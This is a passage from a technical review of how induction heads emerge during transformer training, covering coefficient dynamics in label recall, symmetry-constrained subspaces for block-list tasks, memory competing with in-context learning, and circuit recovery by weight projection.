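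The main text and the appendix give different growth rates for α in the last stage. The proof sketch in the main text gives a rate of o(1/N²), meaning the rate shrinks faster than 1/N² as the list grows. α would then need longer than the theorem allows. The full proof in the appendix shows that α grows at a rate above 1/(8N²), apart from smaller terms, so the stage takes less than about 4N² time, during which β stays below about 5.5.

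### The relation between α and β

The bound of 5.5 is very loose, because the equations tie α and β together exactly. The derivation takes two lines. The loss depends on α and β only through the product βg, so their rates share a common factor, and the third equation can be written as

(e^α + 2N − 2) dα = (2N − 2) β dβ.

Integrating both sides from zero gives

e^α − 1 + (2N − 2)α = (N − 1)β².

Gradient flow therefore conserves the difference between the two sides, which stays at zero throughout training. This keeps the three coefficients on a curved surface in their three-dimensional space, where β alone determines α, while γ can take any value. For long lists, α is close to β²/2, so β is near 1 when α reaches 1/2.

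### A list of eight pairs

With N = 8, the first stage has a simple solution. While β is small, attention is almost uniform and the first equation reduces to dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/8. So γ(t) ≈ 1 − e^(−t/8), which reaches 1/2 at t = 8 ln 2, or about 5.5. For α = 1/2 the exact relation gives β² = (0.65 + 7)/7, so β ≈ 1.05. The later times in this table come from integrating the three equations numerically:

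| Time | γ | β | α | Attention on the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3% | 1.00 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.3% | 0.95 |
| 68 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 6.5% | 0.93 |
| 116 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 6.9% | 0.92 |
| 158 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 22% | 0.50 |

By the theorem's definition, the induction head has emerged at t = 116. But the query still puts only 6.9% of its attention on the correct label, compared with 6.3% under uniform attention. The loss has barely left the plateau of 0.94 that γ reaches without any contribution from attention. The threshold of 1/2 is convenient for the proof, but the model reaches it well before it can do the task.

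The sudden drop comes later, and the equations show why it is sudden. For long lists, α ≈ β²/2 turns the second equation into

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2) / (2N²).

As β grows, α grows with it. The label's position then holds more of its item, so β grows faster. Solving this equation gives constants that the theorem does not specify. β reaches 1/2 after about 0.96N², and α after about 1.71N². The approximate solution goes to infinity at √(2π)N², or about 2.5N², which is when the loss drops. These are leading terms, with corrections of order N. For N = 8 they give 61, 110 and 160, compared with 68, 116 and 158 in the table.

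### What the N² depends on

The times above are for gradient flow on the three coefficients, but training changes the weights. Each coefficient appears in D entries of a weight matrix, and treating it as a single parameter adds up the slopes of all those entries, as in the three-by-three example. Gradient flow on the weights is therefore slower by a factor of D. This factor is the same for all three coefficients, so their order doesn't change, but with D = 32 and a learning rate of 1, the 116 units of time become about 3,700 steps. The 2N items and labels need at least 2N dimensions to be at right angles to each other. If D is kept at 2N as N grows, the number of steps grows like N³ at a fixed learning rate.

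The length of the input vectors can change the order in which the coefficients cross a threshold. Suppose the vectors are still at right angles but have squared length c instead of 1. The attention scores then depend on cα and cβ, and these products grow c² times faster relative to γ than α and β did before. Vectors of 32 standard normal numbers, like those in the constrained-training experiment, have a squared length of about 32, which makes the factor about 1,000. With 16 pairs, the equations predict that attention sharpens when γ is only about 0.25. γ still has to leave zero first, because α and β have no gradient while γ is zero, but it doesn't have to reach 1/2 first.

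It also matters which pair the query refers to. An early label has fewer positions to attend to, so even an untrained first layer copies a larger share of the matching item into it. The first label can attend only to its own item, so it copies that item perfectly. If the query is equally likely to refer to any of eight pairs, the initial slope of β is about three times as large as when it always refers to the last pair, and this ratio grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The theorem's assumption that the query refers to the last pair is therefore the slowest case, and the exact N² law may not hold for random queries.

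If tokens could attend to themselves, the queried item and the query would also hold part of the item after the first layer, so β would raise attention to them as well as to the correct label.

Muşat and colleagues tested the quadratic law by measuring emergence times for different values of N, with D = 256, a learning rate of 100 and batches of 64. The times grew as predicted. The researchers lowered the threshold for α and β to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see. According to the approximate equation, α takes 1.8 times as long as β to reach 1/2, but 4.3 times as long to reach 0.1.

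This test supports the algebra, but it doesn't show whether unconstrained training on random vectors also takes N² time. The inputs were orthonormal, the query came last, and the weights could move only along the three directions. Under these conditions, every sequence has the same loss as a function of the three coefficients, so random batches add no noise. The experiment therefore amounts to solving the three equations in finite steps.

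### Earlier work on the same three quantities

The three coefficients had appeared before anyone derived them from weights. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only network, followed by a small MLP classifier, on lists of eight items, each with a label from a fixed set of 32. Accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the list, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The attention patterns of an induction head appeared only at the jump.

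Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a formula that had just two adjustable strengths, one for attending to the previous token and one for matching the query with a stored copy. Together with the classifier, this reproduced the jump and the way the full network's behaviour depended on the data. To explain why the jump is so abrupt, Reddy wrote down a loss with three parameters, which correspond to α, β and γ. In the letters used here, the correct label's score in the second layer is

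βe^α / (e^α + N).

The formula of Muşat and colleagues has 2N − 2 where Reddy's has N because the label's position differs between the two models. Reddy allowed the queried pair to be anywhere and used N as a typical number of competing positions. In the later model, the pair is always last, so the label has 2N − 2 competitors.

Gradient descent on Reddy's loss also learns the three parameters one after another, starting with the output. But the first step depends on having more possible labels than the list contains. With L possible labels, the slope of the output parameter at zero is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), which vanishes when L = N. Guessing a label from the list then brings no advantage, and the starting point is a saddle, from which some paths lead to the induction head and others to a poor solution. Reddy trained the simplified network with L = N = 8, and only two of six runs found the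 in-context solution. The task of Muşat and colleagues avoids this problem because its labels are new random vectors in every sequence. The average of the list therefore always contains useful information, and γ has a slope of 1/N at the start.

Reddy models attention scores directly and assumes that they depend on only two numbers. The model doesn't cover whether this would remain true if gradient descent trained the full weight matrices. The 19-direction theorem provides most of the argument that it would, and constrained training provides the rest.

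In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a fuller transformer to study which parts of the circuit cause the sudden drop in loss. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each, and they trained it with Adam. Each sequence showed two images with labels and then repeated one of the images as the query. The loss stayed for a while at the level of guessing between the two labels, then fell quickly to almost zero.

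They separated the parts by clamping activations. From the first step of training, they replaced the output of one part of the circuit with what a perfect version would produce, and let the rest learn. They motivated this with a toy model that learns the product of three vectors. When all three vectors learn together, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. With one vector fixed at its final value, the drop comes sooner but is still sudden. With two fixed, the loss falls smoothly from the start.

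In the transformer, they applied the clamps with a single active head in the second layer:

| Perfect from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
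| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden drop comes from three interacting parts: the first layer, the matching of query and stored copy, and the copying of the label. These correspond roughly to α, β and γ, although in a full transformer each part also includes learning which subspaces to read from and write to. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and assumed copying was easy. Singh and colleagues also found that matching took longer to learn with more image classes, and copying took longer with more labels.

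The three-coefficient equations agree with these experiments where we can compare them. A perfect first layer means g = 1 from the start instead of 1/(2N − 1). The initial slope of β is then 2N − 1 times as large, and the whole induction head forms in a time of order N instead of N². If γ is also fixed at 1, only β is left to learn. With two pairs, the speed of β never rises more than about 5% above its starting value, so there is no plateau. With eight pairs, the speed first rises by a factor of 2.7, because attention is harder to move when it is spread over more positions. A smooth curve when only matching is learned may therefore be partly due to the very short lists.

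Unlike a plot of the normal training run, clamping gives causal evidence. In the toy model, a measure of how well one vector has been learned also jumps suddenly in normal training, even though that vector is learned smoothly when the others are in place. Clamping has to be done on activations, though. When Singh and colleagues instead fixed the first layer's weights to those of a finished model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights, because the information was then in the subspace that the second layer was already suited to reading. The disentangled residual stream avoids this problem because each head writes to its own coordinates.

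A full transformer can also learn the same circuit in several heads. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and that head alone reached 98%. Each head could learn the task by itself, but more slowly than all eight together. The emergence times in the three-coefficient theory are for one head per layer, so they don't include this speed-up.

In a later paper on block-list tasks, Musat and colleagues find the same three directions, along with one for memorized associations that competes with them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) study sequences from many different Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They use the symmetry between states to simplify an attention-only transformer, much as rotations simplify label recall. The resulting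 theory explains why the induction head forms abruptly and predicts how its formation time scales with sequence length. They confirm this scaling in a standard transformer with MLPs.

### Longer contexts in other models

A model with only one attention layer helps to explain where the square in N² comes from. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave a simplified attention layer T random vectors of d numbers each and asked it to apply a fixed linear map to the last one. Their analysis reduces training to two variables, one for the output weights and one for the attention score of the last vector. The score has no gradient until the output weights have moved, just as β needs γ. The time to leave the initial plateau is proportional to

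√d · T · ln(ε√d · T),

where ε is the fractional fall in the loss that counts as leaving it. Apart from the logarithm, this is linear in the length of the input, and simulations gave a power of 0.99. An induction head needs a second attention layer, and while that layer's input holds only about 1/(2N) of the item it has to match, learning slows down by another factor of order N.

The exponent depends on the rest of the set-up. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer with Adam on a more realistic version of their task, plateau length grew as T^0.80. Plain stochastic gradient descent was much slower and more sensitive to task difficulty. They also trained transformers on a recall task that an induction head solves, and longer lists delayed learning there too.

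In language models the effect of context length goes the other way. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes B and context lengths C. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was roughly proportional to

1 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Doubling the context therefore cuts the number of updates needed by about 35%. But each update processes twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens needed rises by about 30%. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads didn't form.

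Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the other effects of a longer context. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more predictions to learn from at each update and more repeated word pairs, which an induction head can use. It also puts more distractors between a word and its earlier occurrence. In a recall task with one question per sequence, a longer context only adds distractors. The N² law describes how much harder it becomes to find one relevant pair in a longer list, and in web text the extra training signal more than makes up for that difficulty.

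## Block-list tasks: 28 directions, four of which grow

In label recall, every sequence brings new random vectors, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. In ordinary text, words recur and tend to keep the same neighbours. "York" often follows "New", for example, and a model can learn that pair once and use it everywhere. It can then predict the next word either from the prompt or from an association stored in its weights. In an article about New Delhi, the prompt supports "Delhi" after "New", while the stored association supports "York".

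Musat and colleagues (2026) extended the symmetry argument to tasks that allow both. For a model with two single-head attention layers, they prove that training stays inside a certain 28-dimensional subspace if it starts there. When they trained such a model, only four of the 28 coefficients grew much: the induction head's α, β and γ, and δ, which is for stored associations.

### The tasks

The input of a block-list task is a list of short blocks with k tokens each, followed by a query. The simplest example is the in-context bigram, which is label recall with a vocabulary. From

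```
a b,  g h,  c d,  g
```

the model should predict h. Two-hop induction chains two lookups. From

```
b c,  e f,  a b,  a
```

the model should predict c, because b follows a and c follows b.

Some tokens are common and come in fixed pairs, which the model can memorize. Rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model can't memorize anything about them. Two numbers describe the mixture, the frequency of rare tokens (f_r) and how often the right answer to a common query isn't its usual partner (f_v).

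The position vectors are sinusoidal. For each of several frequencies, a position is a point on a circle, and advancing by one position rotates the point by a fixed angle. Each block starts at its own random angle, which simulates an unknown number of irrelevant words between blocks. The vectors therefore show where a token is within its block but carry no information about the distance between blocks.

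### Four elementary maps

With blocks of two tokens, an attention head can compare two positions in only four ways that respect the symmetry of the data:

| Map | A head that uses it attends to positions that hold |
|---|---|
| Iₜ | the same token |
| C | the partner of its own token |
| Iₚ | the same position vector |
| M | the position vector one step earlier in the block |

A block of k tokens allows up to k − 1 steps back, so it has k position maps: Iₚ, M, M², …, Mᵏ⁻¹. With k = 2, two steps back return to the starting angle, so M² = Iₚ, just as swapping the halves of a vector twice restored it in label recall. One step back and one step forward then have the same map, but a head can't attend to later positions anyway.

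In the second layer the same four maps have more material to work on. Each position now holds its own content and whatever the first head retrieved. The attending position can use either, and so can the position it attends to, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. After the second layer the residual stream has four parts, because the second head retrieves both the original content of a position and what the first head had stored there. The output layer has to produce a token, so it can apply only Iₜ or C to each part, which gives 8 more. The total is

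4 + 16 + 8 = 28.

The isotropic data of Muşat and colleagues have no partners, so C drops out, and the same count gives 3 + 12 + 4 = 19.

For L layers with H heads each, the residual stream has (1 + H)ᴸ parts at the end, and the number of directions is

```
H(k + 2) · [1 + (1+H)² + (1+H)⁴ + … + (1+H)^(2L−2)]  +  2(1+H)^L
```

| Layers | Heads per layer | Directions with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 28 |
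| 2 | 2 | 98 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,428 |

The formula does not depend on the model's width, so making a two-layer model wider adds weights but no directions. Each extra single-head layer, however, roughly quadruples the number of directions.

The disentangled residual stream also doubles in width with every single-head layer, so Musat and colleagues used a width of 128 for two layers and 256 for three. These models have 49,152 and 262,144 weights respectively, counting the merged key-query matrices and the output matrix. That is about 1,800 and 2,600 weights per direction, so the description stays compact relative to the model even though the number of directions grows sharply.

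### The theorem and its six assumptions

Let S be the set of weight settings in which every merged key-query matrix and the output matrix are combinations of the maps above. The theorem is

W in S  ⟹  average gradient at W in S.

A gradient step from a point in S therefore ends in S for any learning rate. The proof follows the same plan as the rotation argument for label recall but uses two other symmetries. One exchanges common tokens while keeping partners together, and the other shifts the starting angles of all blocks. Neither changes any attention score, so the average gradient commutes with both.

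Four tokens are enough to show what this means for the token part of the gradient. Suppose a and b are partners, and so are c and d. If we can exchange a with b, c with d, or one pair with the other without changing the data, the average gradient must have the form

```
        a  b  c  d
   a  [ x  y  z  z ]
   b  [ y  x  z  z ]
   c  [ z  z  x  y ]
   d  [ z  z  y  x ]
```

with one value for a token and itself, one for partners and one for everything else. This equals (x − z)Iₜ + (y − z)C + z11ᵀ, where 11ᵀ is the all-ones matrix.

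The theorem needs six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Common tokens are interchangeable, apart from who their partner is | The pattern of three values shown above |
| Every block has its own random starting angle | No information in the distance between blocks |
| Rare tokens get new embeddings for each sequence, with the same mean and second moment as the common ones | No memorizing of rare tokens |
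| Common embeddings have equal length, stand at right angles to each other and to the position vectors, and average to zero | Tokens and positions stay apart, and the all-ones term disappears |
| Training acts on the merged key-query matrix | One matrix per head, without the freedom to rotate Q and K together |
| Output-value maps stay fixed, and each head writes into its own subspace | The parts of the residual stream stay apart |

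The last one is the most restrictive. In an ordinary transformer, training also changes the output-value maps, so phrases such as "the token that the first head retrieved" no longer refer to fixed coordinates, and different parts of the residual stream can mix. Musat and colleagues sketch an unproved extension that would cover both this case and separate key and query matrices.

Real text doesn't fit the assumption that tokens are interchangeable, because some words occur more often than others. If one pair of partners occurs twice as often as another, its entries in C start with about twice the slope, so each pair needs its own coefficient instead of a single shared δ.

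The fourth assumption contradicts itself. If the embeddings are orthogonal and sum to zero, then the dot product of any embedding with that sum is both its own squared length and zero. Two easy repairs keep training confined but give different counts. We can keep the embeddings orthogonal and accept 11ᵀ as a third token map, which raises the count to 5 + 20 + 12 = 37 directions. This is the map that makes all the off-diagonal entries move in the ten-token block of Nichani and colleagues. Or we can subtract the average from every embedding. With 16 common tokens, the cosine between any two embeddings is then −1/15 instead of zero, and 28 directions are enough.

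An appendix extends the theorem to models with MLPs, but part of the argument fails. It requires the MLP's non-linear function, which acts on each coordinate separately, to commute with both symmetries. The function commutes with exchanging tokens, which only relabels coordinates, but not with shifting the starting angles, which rotates the circles. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 180° gives (−1, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0) because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and the rotation then gives (−1, 0). The argument can therefore work for the tokens but does not cover the position vectors.

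### A recipe for other tasks

The same reasoning gives a procedure for finding the token maps of a new task:

1. Find every exchange of tokens that leaves the task unchanged.
2. Write each exchange as a matrix that acts on the embeddings.
3. Find all matrices that commute with these. There is one basis matrix for every class of ordered token pairs that the exchanges can turn into one another.
4. Use these matrices in place of Iₜ and C, and combine them across layers as before.

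In a vocabulary of countries, their capitals and some unrelated words, swapping France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo leaves the task unchanged. Swapping France with Paris changes it, because the relation runs in one direction. The ordered pairs of words fall into 14 classes, such as "a country and its own capital" or "a country and some other capital". Centring the embeddings within each of the three groups removes nine all-ones matrices, one for each ordered choice of two groups. Five maps remain: the identity on each group, the map from each country to its capital, and the reverse.

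A head can now treat countries and capitals differently, which was impossible when partners were interchangeable. With two position maps, a model with two single-head layers has 7 + 28 + 20 = 55 directions.

The number of directions depends on how many different roles the tokens play. With 16 tokens and no relations among them, only Iₜ remains after centring. If every token had its own role, exchanging any two would change the task, and all 256 entries of a token block could move independently. Real vocabularies are much closer to the second case, so the count is small only in tasks designed to have many interchangeable tokens.

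For positions, the recipe is not enough by itself, because symmetry under angle shifts still allows a different scaling and rotation on each circle. The proof must also use other properties of sinusoidal vectors to reduce these possibilities to the powers of M.

### The four coefficients that grow

Musat and colleagues trained the two-layer model of width 128 on in-context bigrams to see which of the 28 directions training uses. The model had merged key-query matrices and fixed output-value maps. The vocabulary had 16 common and 64 rare tokens, and each token in a sequence was rare with probability 0.9. Each prompt had four pairs and a query. They trained for 250 steps of plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and 256 sequences per batch, which took under a minute on a consumer graphics card. They report a single random seed.

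Four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably. Three belong to the induction head: α multiplies M in the first layer, β multiplies Iₜ between the query and the tokens the first head stored, and γ multiplies Iₜ for the token the second head retrieved. The fourth, δ, multiplies C in the output layer and predicts the query's usual partner without using the rest of the prompt.

They then deleted parts of the trained weights and measured accuracy on two tests. The in-context test uses only rare tokens. The in-weights test uses only common tokens and removes the correct pair from the prompt, so the model can answer only from memory.

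| Directions kept | Training loss | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α, β | 4.38 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| α, γ | 3.99 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| β, γ | 7.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Together, α, β and γ preserve almost all of the in-context accuracy, and removing any one of them destroys it. Without γ, the output matrix is zero, so each of the 80 tokens gets the same probability and the loss is ln 80 = 4.38, as in the table. Without α, the loss is higher than for a uniform guess, so the model confidently predicts wrong tokens.

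The 0.99 accuracy for δ does not depend on δ's size, because when δC is all that remains of the output matrix, multiplying δ by any positive number leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. In the full model, in-weights accuracy is only 0.22, most likely because the induction head still copies some token from the prompt and outweighs the stored association. The experiment shows that δ holds the associations, but they have little effect on the trained model's predictions when the prompt lacks the answer.

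Removing everything except the four directions lowered the training loss from 1.41 to 1.06. The remaining weights are therefore neither zero nor harmless.

Musat and colleagues also repeated the training while projecting the weights back onto the four directions after every step, and got very similar curves. This shows that the four directions are enough to learn the task, as the three were for label recall. They call the result a winning ticket, after the hypothesis that a large random network contains a small one that learns just as well alone. That hypothesis usually concerns a subset of the weights, but here the subset consists of directions, each of which changes many weights at once.

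### How memory slows the induction head

δ has an advantage at the start because it does not depend on any other coefficient. With all weights at zero, its slope is roughly the share of queries whose answer is the usual partner. The slope of γ is roughly the answer's share of the prompt, which is 1/9 with four pairs and a query. If f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, the two slopes are about 0.7 and 0.1. β and α have to wait for γ, as in label recall. Musat and colleagues observed that δ levels off well before the other three have moved much.

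After that, memory weakens the signal that the induction head learns from. In the output layer the error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. When δ is large, this difference is almost zero for every common query with the usual answer, so these queries contribute nothing to the gradients of α, β and γ. Rare queries are unaffected because they have no stored partner. For a common query with an unusual answer, δ raises the probability of a wrong token, but the right token still has nearly all of its probability to gain, so the signal for the induction head stays the same. Memory thus multiplies the average gradient along the induction-head direction by the share of queries that it can't answer:

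f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

| f_r | f_v | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, the model answers 72% of the queries from memory, which leaves 28% of the gradient. If this factor of 0.28 applied to α, β and γ from the start, the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form. In the last row, the model answers every query from memory, so no gradient is left for learning an induction head. In the main experiment, nine tokens in ten were rare, so the factor was at least 0.9 and memory could hardly have delayed the induction head.

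The formula is exact only in the limit of a very large vocabulary, with δ far above the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. It also requires that the query's usual partner appears in no irrelevant block. When irrelevant blocks come from a small set of common tokens, the partner sometimes appears in one by chance, which changes the induction head's gradient. Musat and colleagues estimate this effect to be of order n(1 − f_r) divided by the number of common tokens, where n is the number of blocks. With four blocks, 16 common tokens and f_r = 0.1, that is 0.225, compared with 0.28 for the factor itself, so the formula is only a rough guide for a vocabulary this small.

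If the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, the gradient of the induction head is b times as large, up to a relative error of order b/n. For γ at the start, this is because b copies of the answer make up b times as much of the average that the second head retrieves. The contributions of the irrelevant blocks have random directions and cancel on average. Three copies of the relevant pair would raise the factor of 0.28 to 0.84, nearly offsetting the reduction due to memory. The result assumes that irrelevant blocks greatly outnumber the copies, so it doesn't apply to prompts with only four blocks.

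### Which induction head wins

With two single-head layers, an induction head can form in only one way. With three layers there are three possibilities, because it can use any two of them:

| Layers | Previous position | Matching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

To find out what determines which circuit wins, Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model of width 256 several thousand times on prompts with only rare tokens. They drew the starting values of β and β″ at random between 0 and 0.6, started the other coefficients at zero and projected the weights onto these seven directions after every step. After each run, they measured the loss while keeping only one circuit's coefficients at a time, and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

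Whether a circuit wins can depend on the starting values of coefficients it doesn't use, so the circuit with the largest starting coefficient doesn't always win. Layers 2 and 3 tend to win when their own coefficient, β″, starts large. But a large β helps layers 1 and 3, even though it isn't part of their circuit, and layers 1 and 2 need a large β″ in addition to a large value of their own coefficient, β.

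Musat and colleagues explain this by the parts the circuits share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both need α, so growth in one helps the other grow. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. It needs layer 2 to attend to the previous position, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that layer to match tokens, and it competes with the circuit in layers 1 and 3 for layer 3. A large β″ may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which slows the one in layers 1 and 3. The plot of winning circuits fits this account, with sharp boundaries around the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and a blurred boundary between the two that start in layer 1.

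The equations for label recall suggest why β helps a circuit that doesn't contain it. α has no gradient while β is zero, so a large initial β makes α start changing early, and layers 1 and 3 can then use the same α.

All three solutions lie in the same seven-dimensional part of the 100-dimensional subspace, so knowing the subspace is not enough to predict which circuit the model learns. The experiment kept the weights in those seven directions and varied only two starting values, so it does not show how often training from an ordinary random start produces each circuit.

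### Finding a circuit by projection

The list of directions can also help determine what a trained model does. Most automatic circuit-finding methods look for the attention heads that matter. Projecting the weights onto the elementary maps also shows what each head compares and which part of the residual stream it reads.

Musat and colleagues tried this on two five-layer models they had trained on two-hop induction with AdamW. They projected each model onto its 1,428 directions, then removed directions one by one, each time choosing one whose removal did little damage, until any further removal would raise the loss above a set limit.

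One of the circuits they recovered uses layers 1, 2 and 3. On the input b c, e f, a b, a, it works like this:

1. In the first layer, the second token of every block stores a copy of the first. So c stores b, and the b in "a b" stores a.
2. In the second layer, the b in "a b" looks for a position that has stored b, finds c and copies it.
3. In the third layer, the query a looks for a position that has stored a. It finds b and retrieves the c that b has just picked up.
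4. The output layer predicts c.

The second step works only if "b c" comes before "a b", because b cannot attend to later tokens. The chain always appears in this order in the training data.

The other model's circuit does the same kind of computation using layers 1, 3 and 4, but its last attention step compares positions instead of tokens. The query has already retrieved the position vector of b, which it uses to find b again and read the c stored there.

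| Weights kept | Accuracy, layers 1, 3 and 4 | Accuracy, layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| Projection onto 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Recovered circuit | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| Its four main directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The projection does not reduce accuracy in either model. This is good evidence that whatever the models use lies in the predicted subspace, even though AdamW's updates need not follow the gradient's direction.

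The recovered circuits also contain directions outside the textbook mechanism. The table shows that these raise accuracy substantially, although the main text describes their benefit as marginal. In one model, three additional directions raise accuracy from 0.594 to 0.922. In the other, the only additional direction is a negative coefficient for Iₜ in the second layer. It lowers attention to positions that hold the same token as the attending position, including that position itself, and raises accuracy from 0.719 to 0.844.

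Removing directions one at a time can make the recovered circuit depend on the order of the search. If two directions do the same job, removing either has little effect, but once one is gone the other looks essential. The method also requires knowing where each head writes, which is given in a model with fixed output-value maps. Muşat and colleagues obtained comparable coordinates for their ordinary two-layer transformer from its embeddings and the copies that its heads write.

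### Training that starts outside the subspace

The theorem covers weights that start in S, but random weights do not start there. In the two-layer model, on average only 28/49,152, or 0.06%, of the squared length of a random starting point lies in the 28 directions. Musat and colleagues observed that the weights become aligned with S during training but did not prove that this must happen.

Alignment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it can increase without the weights getting any closer to S. Suppose the part of the weights outside S keeps a length of 1 while the part inside S grows to 5. The part inside S then makes up 25/26 (96%) of the squared length, but the distance to S is still 1.

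Much of the outside part can't shrink under plain SGD. The residual stream entering the first layer of the width-128 model occupies at most 32 dimensions, because the heads have not yet written to the others. At least 15/16 of the directions in that layer's key-query matrix therefore never get a gradient from any sequence. For the same reason, three quarters of the directions in the second layer's matrix get no gradient. Neither do three quarters of those in the output matrix, since only the part of the output that lies in the space of the embeddings affects the prediction. Together, at least 39,936 of the 49,152 directions keep their starting values, so the weights never reach S if those values are random.

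These directions have no effect on the model's behaviour, so they do no harm. The interesting question is what happens in the outside directions that do matter. Nordenfors and colleagues show that near a symmetric subspace the outside part Y approximately obeys

dY/dt = −HY,

where H is the curvature of the loss in the outside directions. Y shrinks where the loss curves upward, stays where it is flat and grows where it curves downward. In label recall, at least one outside direction curves slightly downward at the starting point.

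The same researchers measured how well networks stay near such a subspace. They trained small image classifiers inside the symmetric subspace, then let all the weights move. With full-batch gradient descent, the distance from the subspace was about 10⁻⁷ after 50 passes through the data. With batches of 25 or 100 images it settled at around 10⁻³, and with single images the weights drifted far away. Noise pushes the weights out of the subspace, but with reasonable batch sizes something pulls them back. Because the classifiers started in the subspace, we can't tell from this experiment whether training would reach it from far away.

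Ordinary weight decay also shrinks the outside part of the weights, because it penalizes every direction, including those that never get a gradient. Nordenfors and Flinth penalized only the outside part. Weight decay may have helped the five-layer models, since AdamW normally includes it. It can't explain the alignment in the two-layer model if that run used plain SGD without decay.

Another possible cause is the noise itself. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) analyses how gradient noise can attract SGD to invariant sets, but its definition of invariance is stricter than the block-list theorem's. Training has to stay in the set for every possible sequence of batches. Two neurons with identical weights are an example, because they get the same gradient from every batch and remain identical. The analysis does not cover S, because only the average gradient lies in S and single batches push the weights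 out of it.

Even in sets that meet the definition, noise alone rarely traps the weights. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) finds that equally strong noise in all outward directions does so only if there are very few such directions. Otherwise, the average gradient or weight decay has to pull the weights inward. The two-layer model has 49,124 directions that lead out of S, and at least 9,188 of them may receive gradients.

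*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a theorem about random starts, but it concerns many training runs rather than a single one. If the distribution of starting weights is symmetric, the average prediction over infinitely many runs is exactly symmetric at every moment of training. This also holds for SGD if it applies random symmetry transformations to the data. The distribution of the weights also stays symmetric, so their average over all runs lies in the symmetric subspace.

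A single run can still end far from it. In the earlier two-weight example with loss (uv + 1)², half of the runs from a symmetric random start end with u positive and v negative, and the other half end with the signs reversed. The average of their final weights, u = v = 0, lies on the invariant line, but no run ends there.

Averaging within one run can also remove some of the outside part. In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) averaged a network's weights from several points near the end of training. They show that in very wide networks this reduces the asymmetric part of the error by more than the general improvement from averaging would explain, and experiments with seven kinds of image model support this result. This happens because batch noise keeps moving the weights around a minimum, and these movements cancel in the average.

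The same averaging would help to interpret the block-list experiments. Any part outside the 28 directions that disappears when we average over the last few hundred steps comes from batch noise. Whatever remains is either left over from the random initialization or built up during training, and comparing it with the starting weights would show which.

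## In-context regression: merged or separate key and query matrices

The theorem on block-list tasks assumes that training updates the merged key-query matrix. Ordinary transformers train the query and key matrices separately, which can completely change the path of training even when both versions reach the same solution.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares merged and separate key and query matrices in a single attention layer without the softmax, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The loss stays flat and then drops once when the matrices are merged, but drops several times when they are separate and the heads are narrow. Each of these several drops comes from one more head starting to work.

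### The weights that affect the answer

Each prompt contains N examples and a query. An example is a vector x of D numbers with a label y = w·x. The rule w is the same throughout a prompt, but every new prompt has a new w, made of D independent standard normal numbers. The vectors x are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. Each eigenvector of Λ is a direction in which x varies independently of the others, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The model gets the prompt as a matrix,

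```
[ x₁  x₂  …  x_N  x_q ]
[ y₁  y₂  …  y_N   0  ]
```

and has to predict w·x_q in place of the zero. The attention layer uses its raw scores, divided by N, as attention weights. It is still a non-linear function of the prompt, because the scores multiply the content that they select.

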